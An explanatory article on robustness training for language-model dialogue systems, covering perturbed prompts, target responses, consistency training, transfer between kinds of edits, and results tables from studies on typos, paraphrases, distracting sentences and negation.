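# Training language models on perturbed inputs and corrected outputs to make dialogue systems robust

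## Perturbed inputs, corrected outputs and how training uses them

Most current dialogue systems, which are programs that converse with users, run on a language model, a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Such a system can answer a question correctly but fail when the same question contains a spelling mistake, is reworded or comes with a remark that suggests a wrong answer. In one group of remedies, developers alter questions in ways that don't change the right answer, pair each altered question with the answer the system should give, and train the model on the pairs. These methods have no shared name, but individual ones are called adversarial training, consistency training and domain randomization, a term from robotics. The model being trained often writes part of the data itself.

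This training aims for robustness, which the survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a model's ability to stay accurate, consistent and reliable however users phrase their questions. In *LANTERN* (2026), an evaluation on multiple-choice questions and instruction-following tasks, minor typos caused moderate drops in accuracy, and larger models were not consistently more robust. The hard question for all these methods is whether a model trained on some kinds of edits also withstands kinds that were not in its training.

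### One booking request

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user complete a task such as a booking. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, describe the classic design, in which the system keeps a frame, a form with slots for details such as the city, date and time, and fills the slots from what the user writes. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (2021) notes that in popular usage "chatbot" covers both these systems and those for casual talk. Each contribution by one speaker is a turn.

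Suppose a user tells a rail-booking system, "Book two seats on the 9 am train from Leeds to York on Friday, and tell me if I have to change," and the timetable lists this train as direct. The correct response is to book the seats and tell the user that there is no change. The user's original message is the clean prompt. A perturbation is an edit to the clean prompt that should not normally change the correct response, and the edited message is the perturbed prompt. The target response is the output paired with the perturbed prompt in training.

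| Edit | What the user writes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "…the 9 am trian from Leeds to York on Firday…" | Unchanged |
| Synonym | "Reserve two seats…" | Unchanged |
| Paraphrase | "Two of us need to get from Leeds to York by rail on Friday, leaving at 9 am. Is it direct?" | Unchanged |
| Added opinion | The clean prompt, then "I'm fairly sure you change at Harrogate." | Unchanged |
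| Several turns | "I need a train to York," with the other details in later messages | Unchanged once every detail is in |
| New date | "…on Saturday…" | Books Saturday |
| Self-correction | "…on Friday, no, sorry, Saturday…" | Books Saturday |

Speech recognition also introduces errors. *RADDLE* (2020), a test suite for task-oriented dialogue systems, gives the example of a recogniser that turns "what's available" into "once available".

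Splitting a prompt over several turns needs more care than adding a typo, because the model should reply with a question until the last detail arrives. For a fair comparison, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) require in *Found in Conversation* that the messages together carry exactly the information of the single prompt and that no message suffice alone. Models can still do much worse when an instruction is split. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), they averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces.

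### Edits that should change the answer

The edits in the last two rows of the table should change the system's output, even though they look much like the others. A new date is a one-word edit, smaller than the paraphrase, but a system that still books Friday has failed. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built this distinction into their testing method, CheckList. An invariance test applies an edit that should leave the output the same, and a directional test applies one that should move the output in a known direction. They ran both tests on two models that judged whether two questions were duplicates, and both models made errors on each test. Swapping two neighbouring letters wrongly changed the answer in 18.2% and 12.0% of cases. Changing a person's name in only one question should have made the two questions different, but the models failed this test in 35.1% and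 30.1% of cases.

Noise is even harder to separate from meaning in spoken language. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, includes both fillers such as "um" and self-corrections that replace a detail mid-sentence. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which simulates customer service, includes customers who type hurriedly but give accurate details and others who state a wrong booking date and correct it in the next turn. A system that learned to treat every hesitation as noise would handle the hurried typist but book the wrong day for the customer who corrected the date.

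Training data must distinguish edits that preserve the user's meaning from edits that change it, because the training procedure has no access to what the user meant. If the dataset pairs "on Saturday" with a booking for Friday, every such example pushes the model towards ignoring the date. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the danger on classifiers of handwritten digits. One model was mathematically guaranteed to give the right answer on 87% of test images under any pixel change up to a set size. The researchers then altered images within that size until people read a different digit, which meant that the model should have changed its answer too. It agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand.

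Added opinions are difficult to handle because some are true. The user who mentions Harrogate may have seen a notice about engineering works. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models to disregard hints about the answer, and correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Whoever builds the dataset decides which remarks count as irrelevant, and the model learns from that decision.

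### From clean prompts to a trained model

Most versions of the method share six steps: choose clean prompts, perturb them, obtain target responses, filter the pairs, fine-tune the model and test it.

Choosing clean prompts includes setting some aside for testing before perturbing them, so that no altered copy of a test question ends up in the training data. For example, in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used 14,222 pairs of prompts to train against the influence of added user opinions, and tested on 6,000 pairs from different questions.

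A simple rule can swap two letters, and a template can insert "I think the answer is B", but paraphrasing usually requires a translation system or a language model. Stronger models are not always better at perturbing text. For *AgentRobustBench*, a benchmark for models that operate software tools, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used the older GPT-4o-mini to write typos because stronger models tended to silently correct the spelling or refuse to add errors.

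Target responses come from people, another model or the model being trained, and their source affects what that model can learn.

Filtering removes pairs in which the edit changed the meaning. In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019), an automatic paraphraser turned "are the roads icy" into "are the roads snowy", which is a different question. The researchers relabelled the paraphrases by hand instead of copying the old labels. Later projects use a language model as a judge for much of this checking. Zhou and colleagues used one to audit their edits. It accepted a reworded request to reschedule an appointment because the appointment number, date and doctor were unchanged, but gave a lower rating to a tool description in which "standard deviation" had become a "variance measure". Chen and colleagues check a split request by listing its pieces in one message, and accept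 the split only if the model scores as well on the list as on the original.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on this smaller, chosen dataset. Developers often mix in ordinary examples to protect the model's other abilities. They then need to test the model on both clean and perturbed prompts and compare it with two reference models: the original, and one given the same fine-tuning on clean data. Without the clean-data model, they can't tell whether an improvement came from the perturbations or just from more training on the task.

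The training signal in the basic version is the standard loss for language models. Call the clean prompt $x$, the perturbed prompt $\tilde{x}$ and the target response $y$, which consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1$ to $y_T$. The model, with adjustable weights $\theta$, reads the perturbed prompt and the target up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually come next:

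$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_t \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<t}\right)$$

If the next token is "Friday" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these terms. The model conditions on $\tilde{x}$, which contains the typo or stray opinion, but $y$ is the answer that suits $x$, so the model is trained to give the clean answer after reading the perturbed question.

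Some versions use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the model's full set of next-token probabilities with a reference set. The divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, measures how far a probability distribution $Q$ is from another, $P$, and equals zero only when the two are the same. Han and colleagues apply it token by token to responses that the model samples during training, and Chen and colleagues use a symmetric variant.

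### Where the target response comes from

A human label can be right where the model is wrong, so it can teach the model something new. But human labels cost money and go out of date. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes one form of this, called specification staleness, in which the developer changes the rules for good responses but the stored answers still follow the old ones.

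Another model can write thousands of targets cheaply. The student may gain from a stronger model, but it may also pick up the lower quality of an older or weaker one along with the robustness, a problem Irpan and colleagues call capability staleness. A stronger model may not be available. Chen and colleagues point out that even leading models lose accuracy when a request arrives in pieces, so none of them is an obvious teacher for that problem.

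The remaining source is the model's own response to the clean prompt $x$. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) samples a response $y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$ from the model with its initial weights $\theta_0$, then fine-tunes the model to produce $y$ on the related prompts. This needs no labels, and the targets are as current as the model, but it also copies the model's mistakes. In the training data of Gupta and colleagues, 239 hints named the correct answer, and for 144 of them the clean response of one model, Gemma-2-2B, disagreed with the hint, so the training target was wrong. A developer who has an answer key can avoid this by keeping only correct responses, as Chen and colleagues do.

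Data is self-generated when the model being trained wrote the perturbations, the target responses or both. Few projects have that model write all the data. In *Found in Conversation*, GPT-4o split the requests into pieces, GPT-4o-mini worded and checked the replies that ask for missing details, and the model being trained wrote every final answer.

### Measuring what noise costs

A common measure of robustness is relative degradation, the share of clean performance that a model loses on perturbed inputs:

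$$\text{relative degradation} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{perturbed score}}{\text{clean score}}$$

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) report that StarCoderBase-1B, a small code-writing model, solved 15.3% of a set of programming problems from clean descriptions and 3.0% from perturbed ones. The loss is 12.3 points, or about 80% of the clean score. For a booking system, the score would be the task success rate, the percentage of conversations that end in the right booking.

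Relative degradation is meaningful only alongside the clean and perturbed scores, because dividing by the clean score can make a weak model look excellent. After fine-tuning on perturbed data, another model in the same experiments, CodeGen-2B, scored 14.2% on clean problems and 14.7% on perturbed ones, so its relative degradation was slightly below zero. DeepSeek-Coder scored 50.0% and 42.4%, a relative degradation of 15.2%. CodeGen-2B is more robust by this measure, but a user who makes typos gets a working program from DeepSeek-Coder nearly three times as often.

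### What counts as transfer

Transfer is improvement on a kind of perturbation that was absent from training. A grid with training data in the rows and test data in the columns shows it. The scores here are the percentages of problems that versions of StarCoderBase-1B solved in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

| Fine-tuning data | Clean test | Character edits | Word edits | Sentence edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
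| None (original model) | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Clean data only | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character edits | 17.9 | **15.6** | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word edits | 17.1 | 14.5 | **16.5** | 16.8 |
| Sentence edits | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | **20.0** |

Bold cells show scores for models trained and tested on the same kind of perturbation. The other six cells in the bottom three rows show how well training on one kind transfers to another. Only two of these six scores beat fine-tuning on clean data alone, and the larger gain is 0.9 points. All six beat the original model, but that comparison leaves out the effect of fine-tuning itself. For example, training on character edits raises the score on word edits from 2.9% to 15.2%, while fine-tuning on clean data alone raises it to 18.4%.

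Training on word edits barely changed the score on character edits, which was 14.3% for the model trained only on clean data and 14.5% for the model trained on word edits. Relative degradation would make the improvement look larger, since it fell from 33% to 15%, but it fell mainly because the clean score dropped.

A test can also differ from training by less than this grid implies. The easiest test keeps the perturbation and changes the question, so a model trained on "I think the answer is B" is given the same sentence with an unseen question. Success shows that the model did not merely memorise answers. A harder test keeps the kind of perturbation but changes its form, so that "I think" becomes "my teacher told me", or the remark moves from the start of the prompt to the end. The hardest test uses another kind of perturbation, such as typos for a model trained only on opinions. Only this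 last test shows whether training on one kind of perturbation protects against another, and good results reported on "held-out" data, meaning data kept out of training, may come from only the easiest test.

Gupta and colleagues ran all three tests, and the results differed. On new questions, all four training methods reduced the influence of wrong hints. Rewording the hints made little difference as long as they stayed before the answer options. When the hint moved to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its effect. Training gave weaker protection against five other kinds of misleading cue than against the kind it used. These five included a planted earlier answer and a set of wrong worked examples.

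Zhou and colleagues measured the gap for models that use software tools, though they rewarded correct tool calls during training instead of supplying target texts. Given misleading tool descriptions, a model trained the same way on clean data was right 18.8% of the time. Training on other kinds of perturbation, such as typos and duplicate tools, raised accuracy to 23.0%. Accuracy reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included misleading descriptions. The other perturbations alone therefore produced a little over a third of the gain achieved when misleading descriptions were included.

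Such figures depend on how the researcher divides perturbations into kinds. Swapped letters and random capitals, for example, can count as one kind or two. With a finer division, a new form of a known edit counts as a new kind, which makes transfer look easier than it is.

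## 2017–2024: does training on one kind of edit help against another?

The early evidence on transfer comes mostly from models that answered questions about a passage, translated sentences or classified short texts. Each model did only one of these tasks and was far smaller than the models behind today's dialogue systems, so the scores below may not apply to them. The experiments still matter because several compared different kinds of edit, and because some apparent gains in robustness had other causes.

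### Distracting sentences in reading passages

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from its paragraph. Jia and Liang ended each paragraph with an extra sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer was John Elway. In the added sentence, a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model that had answered "John Elway" before the sentence was added then answered "Jeff Dean".

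A program wrote these sentences. It replaced names and numbers in the question with similar ones and other words with their opposites, chose a false answer of the right type from a fixed list, and combined the altered question and false answer into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer. Each remaining sentence was then tried on the model, and the most damaging one was kept. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Human readers scored 92.6% on the original paragraphs and 89.2% when a random sentence from the approved set was added.

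The models here failed to respond to a difference that mattered, whereas a model that fails on a typo responds to one that doesn't. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, and other researchers later found it in dialogue models. To test whether training could fix it, Jia and Liang retrained one model, BiDAF, on the original data plus a distracting sentence for each training example. They left out the crowdworkers, who would have cost too much at that scale.

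| Test paragraphs | F1, original training data | F1, distracting sentences added to training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distracting sentence at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Other false answers, sentence at the start | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining recovered most of the performance lost to the original attack and barely lowered performance on unaltered paragraphs. Jia and Liang then changed the attack slightly by moving the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and drawing the false answers from a new list, with "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The gain from retraining fell from 35.6 points to 4.9.

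They concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers that the program usually proposed. Both habits lower the training loss without requiring the model to read more carefully. Because the new attack changed the position and the answers together, we can't tell from the scores which habit mattered more. The new attack was also only a variant of the same kind of edit.

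### Spelling errors in translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared several kinds of spelling noise in systems that translated TED talks into English. Their artificial noise included swapping two neighbouring letters, shuffling all the letters of a word and replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key. For natural noise, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia articles and language learners' essays, and substituted one wherever a word in the talks had a recorded misspelling. They trained a separate model on each kind of noise and tested it on all of them.

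The table gives their results for French in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Bold type marks noise that was also in the training text.

| Training text | Clean | Swapped letters | Shuffled letters | Wrong keys | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.0 | **42.6** | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Shuffled letters | 39.5 | 39.5 | **39.7** | 3.1 | 16.6 |
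| Wrong keys | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | **38.9** | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | **36.0** |
| Shuffled, wrong keys and human errors | 37.0 | 36.9 | **36.6** | **35.3** | **31.8** |

Training on shuffled letters prepared the model for swapped letters but not vice versa, which makes sense because a swap is a mild shuffle. Training on one broad class of noise barely helped against another. Models trained on swapped or shuffled letters even did worse on wrong keys than the model trained only on clean text. None of the artificial noises helped with human errors.

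A translation model trained on a mix of three kinds of noise handled all three, but it scored 5.6 points lower on clean text than the model trained on clean text. This isn't evidence that training on one kind of noise helps against another, because the model was trained on all three.

Belinkov and Bisk then read about 40 of the human errors in German to find out why training on artificial noise had prepared models so poorly for them. About a third were phonetic spellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out letters, neither of which their artificial noise reproduced.

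Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added the missing operation. They left 60% of the words in their training text clean. In each of the others, they deleted, inserted or replaced a random letter, or swapped it with its neighbour, using each edit equally often. This raised BLEU from 12.5 to 23.3 on German text with as many human errors as the error lists allowed, and lowered it by only 0.7 points on clean German.

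They also removed one operation at a time from the mixture. Removing deletions lowered the score on human errors from 23.3 to 15.0, while removing swaps lowered it only to 23.1. Most of the benefit therefore depended on deletions, which are common in human misspellings and which Belinkov and Bisk hadn't used. The model hadn't trained on collected human errors, but it had trained on many words with a letter missing, so its improvement on human errors counts as transfer only if the two are treated as different kinds of edit.

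The same training did not consistently help on Reddit posts, where spelling is not the main difficulty. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that such posts don't contain especially many misspellings. They differ from standard text in their new words, grammar, emoticons and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique". These results therefore give developers no reason to expect that training a chatbot on random typos will help it cope with slang.

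### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail on altered inputs because its training data contained nothing like them, or because it can't handle them even after training on them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed distinguishing these cases by fine-tuning a trained model on a small number of altered examples, then testing it again on both original and altered data.

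They distinguish three outcomes:

1. The model catches up on the altered data and keeps its score on the original data. The original training set probably lacked variety.
2. Neither score changes. The model itself is probably the problem.
3. The score on the original data falls, whatever happens on the altered data. The two datasets differ in some way that pulls the model in different directions, such as how often each label occurs.

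Most of their tests used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they appended the empty phrase "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the second sentence, two older models lost accuracy. One of them, ESIM, showed the first outcome, recovering more than 90% of the loss after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Spelling errors produced the second outcome, with fine-tuning barely helping either model. A version of ESIM that read words letter by letter did no better.

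Examples with arithmetic produced the third outcome. ESIM closed the gap after 100 examples, but its accuracy on the original data fell substantially. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu, Schwartz and Smith found a simpler explanation. In 35% of the altered examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral". Three such rules were enough to score above 80%. A model that adopts them does well on the altered test but badly on other data.

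They repeated the procedure with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, and 400 examples closed more than 60% of BiDAF's gap. This time the score on unaltered paragraphs fell by 7%, whereas Jia and Liang saw almost no loss when they retrained the model on altered and unaltered paragraphs together.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith tested each model only on the kind of alteration it had trained on, so their results don't measure transfer, but they do show two problems to watch for when measuring it. A model may recover quickly by learning a rule about one phrase, and it can learn to give the same label every time if that label dominates the training set.

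### Which edits a model learns to notice

Training on altered data removes more of the damage from some edits than from others. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difference to an edit's "learnability", meaning how easily a model learns to detect it.

To measure it for film reviews, they ignore the real labels and randomly assign each review a 0 or a 1. They then apply one edit, such as replacing letters with digits, to a proportion $p$ of the training reviews labelled 1 and to none of those labelled 0. The edit is now the only clue to the label. After training, they take the test reviews labelled 1 and compare the model's accuracy on edited and unedited copies:

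$$\text{learnability}(p) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{edited}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{unedited}}$$

A model that detects the edit perfectly correctly labels every edited copy 1 and wrongly labels every unedited copy 0, so the edit's learnability is 1. If the model can't detect the edit, its accuracy is the same on both copies and the learnability is 0. Every model reached the maximum when the researchers edited all the training reviews labelled 1. Differences appeared when edits were rare, so the researchers repeated the measurement with values of $p$ from 0.1% to 100% and combined the results, giving weight to the low values. On the film reviews, letters replaced by digits were the easiest edit to learn on average, and missing or extra spaces were the hardest.

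Zhang and colleagues tested four models with eight edits on three datasets. The more learnable an edit was, the more it hurt a model that had never trained on it, with rank correlations between −0.64 and −0.82 (on a scale from −1 to 1). Learnable edits also brought the largest gains when the researchers added edited examples to the training data, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. On this account, training on an edit should help most when the model learns to detect the edit quickly.

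This may be partly arithmetic, because an edit that does more damage leaves more to recover. Zhang and colleagues argue that learnability also explains both the damage and the recovery, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown that it causes the damage. They also tested each model on the same edit it had trained on, so high learnability is no reason to expect gains on other edits. It might even make such gains less likely, since a model that easily recognises an edit can learn a response to that edit alone, as BiDAF seems to have done with final sentences.

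*Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022) reports that training on one kind of edit helped against closely related ones. The researchers altered bullying posts with eight methods, most of which used a language model to replace important words. Their classifier caught 53.7% of the unaltered bullying posts and an average of 39.9% of the altered ones. After further training on posts in which the language model BERT had replaced important words, it caught more of the posts altered by each of the other seven methods, with an average gain of 15.8 percentage points. The smallest gain, 3.1 points, was on text that another model had written freely instead of substituting words.

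Several of those methods were variants of BERT, so the classifier had trained on edits similar to some of those in the test. The result was very different for a simpler tool that inserts dictionary synonyms and makes random changes. Training on its output improved detection of its own edits by 27.0 points, but the effect on detection of the other seven methods' edits ranged from a loss of 9.8 points to a gain of 3.4.

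All the added training posts were bullying posts, which could have made the classifier more likely to flag any post. That would raise these scores, since they count only the bullying posts it caught. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler tool also added only bullying posts, and training on those didn't help against other kinds of edit. Training on BERT's substitutions slightly lowered the F1 score on unaltered posts, from 0.563 to 0.538.

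### Five edits to statements about tables

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, tested whether training on each of five kinds of edit helps against the others. Their task was to decide whether a statement follows from a table of facts from Wikipedia, contradicts it or does neither. They started with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, already trained on unaltered statements. They fine-tuned five copies, each on 500 examples of a different kind of edit, and tested every copy on all five kinds. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and bold marks the kind of edit each copy was trained on.

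| Fine-tuning data | Original test | Typos | Negation | Numbers | Locations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.7 | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Typos | 75.3 | **59.2** | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 52.8 | **71.9** | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 |
| Numbers | 62.1 | 47.3 | 49.6 | **85.4** | 83.0 | 57.6 |
| Locations | 55.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | **86.1** | 53.5 |
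| Paraphrases | 73.6 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | **66.8** |

Training on one kind of edit lowered the score on another in 12 of the 20 possible pairings. The two largest gains were between numbers and locations. Number training raised accuracy on location edits from 70.2% to 83.0%, and location training raised accuracy on number edits from 67.2% to 84.6%. But number training also lowered accuracy on typos from 57.3% to 47.3% and on the original test from 72.7% to 62.1%. Negation training raised accuracy on negation edits by 25 points but brought almost no gain elsewhere.

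Training on typos or paraphrases had little effect even when the test used the same kind of edit. Typo training raised the score on typos by 1.9 points, and paraphrase training lowered the score on paraphrases by 0.3 points. With 1,000 test statements per kind, a score can move by a point or two by chance, so the small gains from training on one of these kinds and testing on the other are weak evidence of transfer.

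### Do changed labels explain the pattern?

Some of these edits change the correct label. In one example, a table gives the start date of a comic series, and the statement that the series has run for over 5 years is true. Changing 5 to 10 makes the statement false. Replacing the Asian branch of a publisher with a British one or changing "is" to "isn't" has the same effect. Typos and paraphrases do not change the label. The transfer between numbers and locations therefore comes mostly from learning to notice a changed detail, like the new date in the booking request, and not from learning to ignore noise.

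The label changes would explain much of the grid. A model can score well on edited numbers and locations by calling statements false more often, but it would then also reject true statements that contain only a typo. This would be the third outcome described by Liu, Schwartz and Smith.

An earlier experiment on the same dataset gives some support. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, separated edits that changed the label from edits that kept it. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on 100 edited statements raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 57.9% where the edit had changed the label, but lowered it from 69.6% to 65.7% where it had not.

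Accuracy on the full original test also fell, from 74.9% to 67.4%. It fell by less than a point on a sample of original statements that the table either supported or contradicted, so most of the loss was probably on neutral statements, which the table neither supports nor contradicts. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues had left neutral statements out of the edited data, so "neutral" was not the right answer for any of the 100 fine-tuning examples. A shortage of one label can therefore lower accuracy in a way that looks like a failure of robustness. The grid doesn't show whether this also happened in the later experiment.

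Gupta, Pandya and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on numbers and typos together. It scored 70.9% on the original test and 57.0% on typos, compared with 62.1% and 47.3% after training on numbers alone. On paraphrases, which were in neither training set, it scored 64.4% instead of 57.6%. Its accuracy on locations was still 77.7%, well above the starting model's. Adding typos, which don't change the label, thus removed most of the harm and kept more than half of the useful transfer. The typo examples may have helped simply because they resembled the original data.

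Label changes can't be the whole explanation, though. Negation changes labels too, but negation training raised the score on numbers by only 2.4 points and slightly lowered the score on locations. Number and location edits both replace one detail in the statement with another, whereas negation reverses the claim. Training can also improve accuracy both on edits that change the label and on edits that preserve it. When Gupta, Bhat and colleagues edited the tables instead of the statements, fine-tuning on 100 examples raised accuracy by 6.4 points where the label changed and by 5.4 points where it stayed the same. Changed labels probably explain much of the harm, and the shared form of number and location edits probably explains why training on one helped with the other.

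### One kind after another, or all together

A developer who can't rely on transfer can train on every kind of edit. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, with 500 examples of each of five kinds. Sequential training covers one kind at a time, while mixed training combines all five.

| Training | Typos | Negation | Numbers | Locations | Paraphrases | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
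| Starting model | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 | – |
| Typos, paraphrases, negation, locations, then numbers | 48.8 | 54.6 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.6 | +4.4 |
| Locations, numbers, negation, typos, then paraphrases | 56.5 | 45.1 | 60.0 | 71.6 | 65.8 | −1.9 |
| All five mixed | 57.0 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 65.6 | +8.5 |

Sequential training causes catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a model learned earlier. When typos and paraphrases came last, the model scored 60.0% on numbers and 45.1% on negation, both below the starting model's scores, even though it had trained on 500 examples of each. When numbers came last, the model scored 85.4% on them, but its accuracy on typos and paraphrases had fallen by about 10 points. A developer who patches a chatbot against one complaint at a time risks the same result unless each new round of training also includes examples from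 the earlier ones.

Mixed training did better on average and left accuracy on the original test almost unchanged, at 72.6%. But all of the average gain came from negation, numbers and locations. The mixed model scored slightly below the starting model on typos and paraphrases, the two kinds of edit a robust model should ignore.

The researchers then tested the mixed models on a kind of edit that none of them had seen. They moved words around in about 100 statements, so that "was born inside of the U.S." became "was inside born of the U.S." The starting model answered 79% correctly. After mixed training with 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 examples of each kind of edit, the scores were 73.4%, 73.2%, 71.6%, 74.0% and 74.6%. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues took the rise towards the end as a sign that more mixed training makes a model more robust to unseen edits, but all five scores are below the starting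 model's. The drop could be chance, since there were only about 100 statements, but the test gives no evidence that training on five kinds of edit helped the model with a sixth.

### Examples in the prompt

The same researchers also tested GPT-3.5, a much larger model from OpenAI, mostly without fine-tuning it. They described one kind of edit in the prompt and included three edited and three unedited examples, with the reasoning behind each answer. They then asked the model about statements with all five kinds of edit.

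Here, examples of one kind did seem to help with others. With instructions alone, GPT-3.5's accuracy averaged 57.6% across the five kinds. With typo examples in the prompt, the average was 67.1%, and accuracy rose on every kind, including by 12.3 points on negation. The researchers suggest that describing one kind of noise prepares the model for others.

But the instructions-only prompt contained no examples, so this comparison mixes the effect of the edits with the effect of having worked examples. A fairer comparison is the prompt with six unedited examples and their reasoning, which averaged 64.2%. Only the typo prompt beat that figure, by 2.9 points, and it did worse than the unedited examples on negation. The prompts about negation, numbers, locations and paraphrases averaged between 61.2% and 63.2%. Most of the apparent transfer therefore came from giving GPT-3.5 examples of the task,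 whether or not they contained edits.

The prompts did not lower GPT-3.5's score on unaltered statements as much as fine-tuning on numbers had lowered RoBERTa's, which fell by more than 10 points. GPT-3.5 scored between 68.1% and 73.8% with the five prompts, compared with 69.1% with instructions alone and 72.2% with the six unedited examples. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can remove examples that don't help.

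## 2018–2023: noisy user language in dialogue systems

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers repeated many of these experiments on dialogue systems, whose users also hesitate and change their minds in mid-sentence.

### Too sensitive or too stable

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, distinguished over-sensitivity, where a model changes its response after an edit that preserves the meaning, from over-stability, where it keeps its response after an edit that changes the meaning. Distracting sentences had already exposed over-stability in reading-comprehension models.

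Their main experiments used models that wrote replies in technical-support chats about Ubuntu, an operating system. Five "Should-Not-Change" edits tested for over-sensitivity, and two "Should-Change" edits tested for over-stability. One of the "Should-Change" edits negated a verb, and the other replaced a word with its antonym, changing "You need to install Ubuntu" to "You need to uninstall Ubuntu".

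The table scores how well the technical verbs in replies from VHRED, one of the models, matched those in the original human replies. VHRED scored 5.94 on unaltered chats before the extra training.

| Edit | Edited chats, before training on the edit | Edited chats, after | Unaltered chats, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring words swapped | 6.10 | 6.47 | 6.42 |
| Common words dropped | 5.49 | 6.23 | 6.29 |
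| Words and phrases paraphrased | 5.38 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
| Whole utterances paraphrased | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
| Grammar errors | 5.60 | 5.93 | 6.05 |
| Negation | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| Antonyms | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |

For the first five edits, Niu and Bansal paired the edited chat with the original reply and used the standard loss. That would have taught the wrong lesson for negation and antonyms, where the original reply no longer fits. They had no correct new replies to use instead, so they kept training on the unaltered chats and added a second term to the loss:

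$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \sum_i \max\left(0,\; M + \log P(t_i \mid a_i) - \log P(t_i \mid s_i)\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the original chat, $a_i$ the edited one and $t_i$ the original reply. With the margin $M$ set to 0.1, the penalty disappears once the original reply is about 10.5% more probable after the original chat than after the edited one. This is why the scores for negation and antonyms were supposed to fall. A lower score shows that the model moved away from the original reply, but the new reply could still be wrong.

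Training on all five Should-Not-Change edits together raised the score on unaltered chats to 6.74. Human judges preferred this model's replies in 49% of comparisons and the original model's in 28%. Some of the improvement may have come from longer training, because the main results include no model given the same extra training on unaltered chats. Niu and Bansal also tested each model only on unaltered chats and on the edit it had trained on, so they have no evidence on whether training on one edit helps with others.

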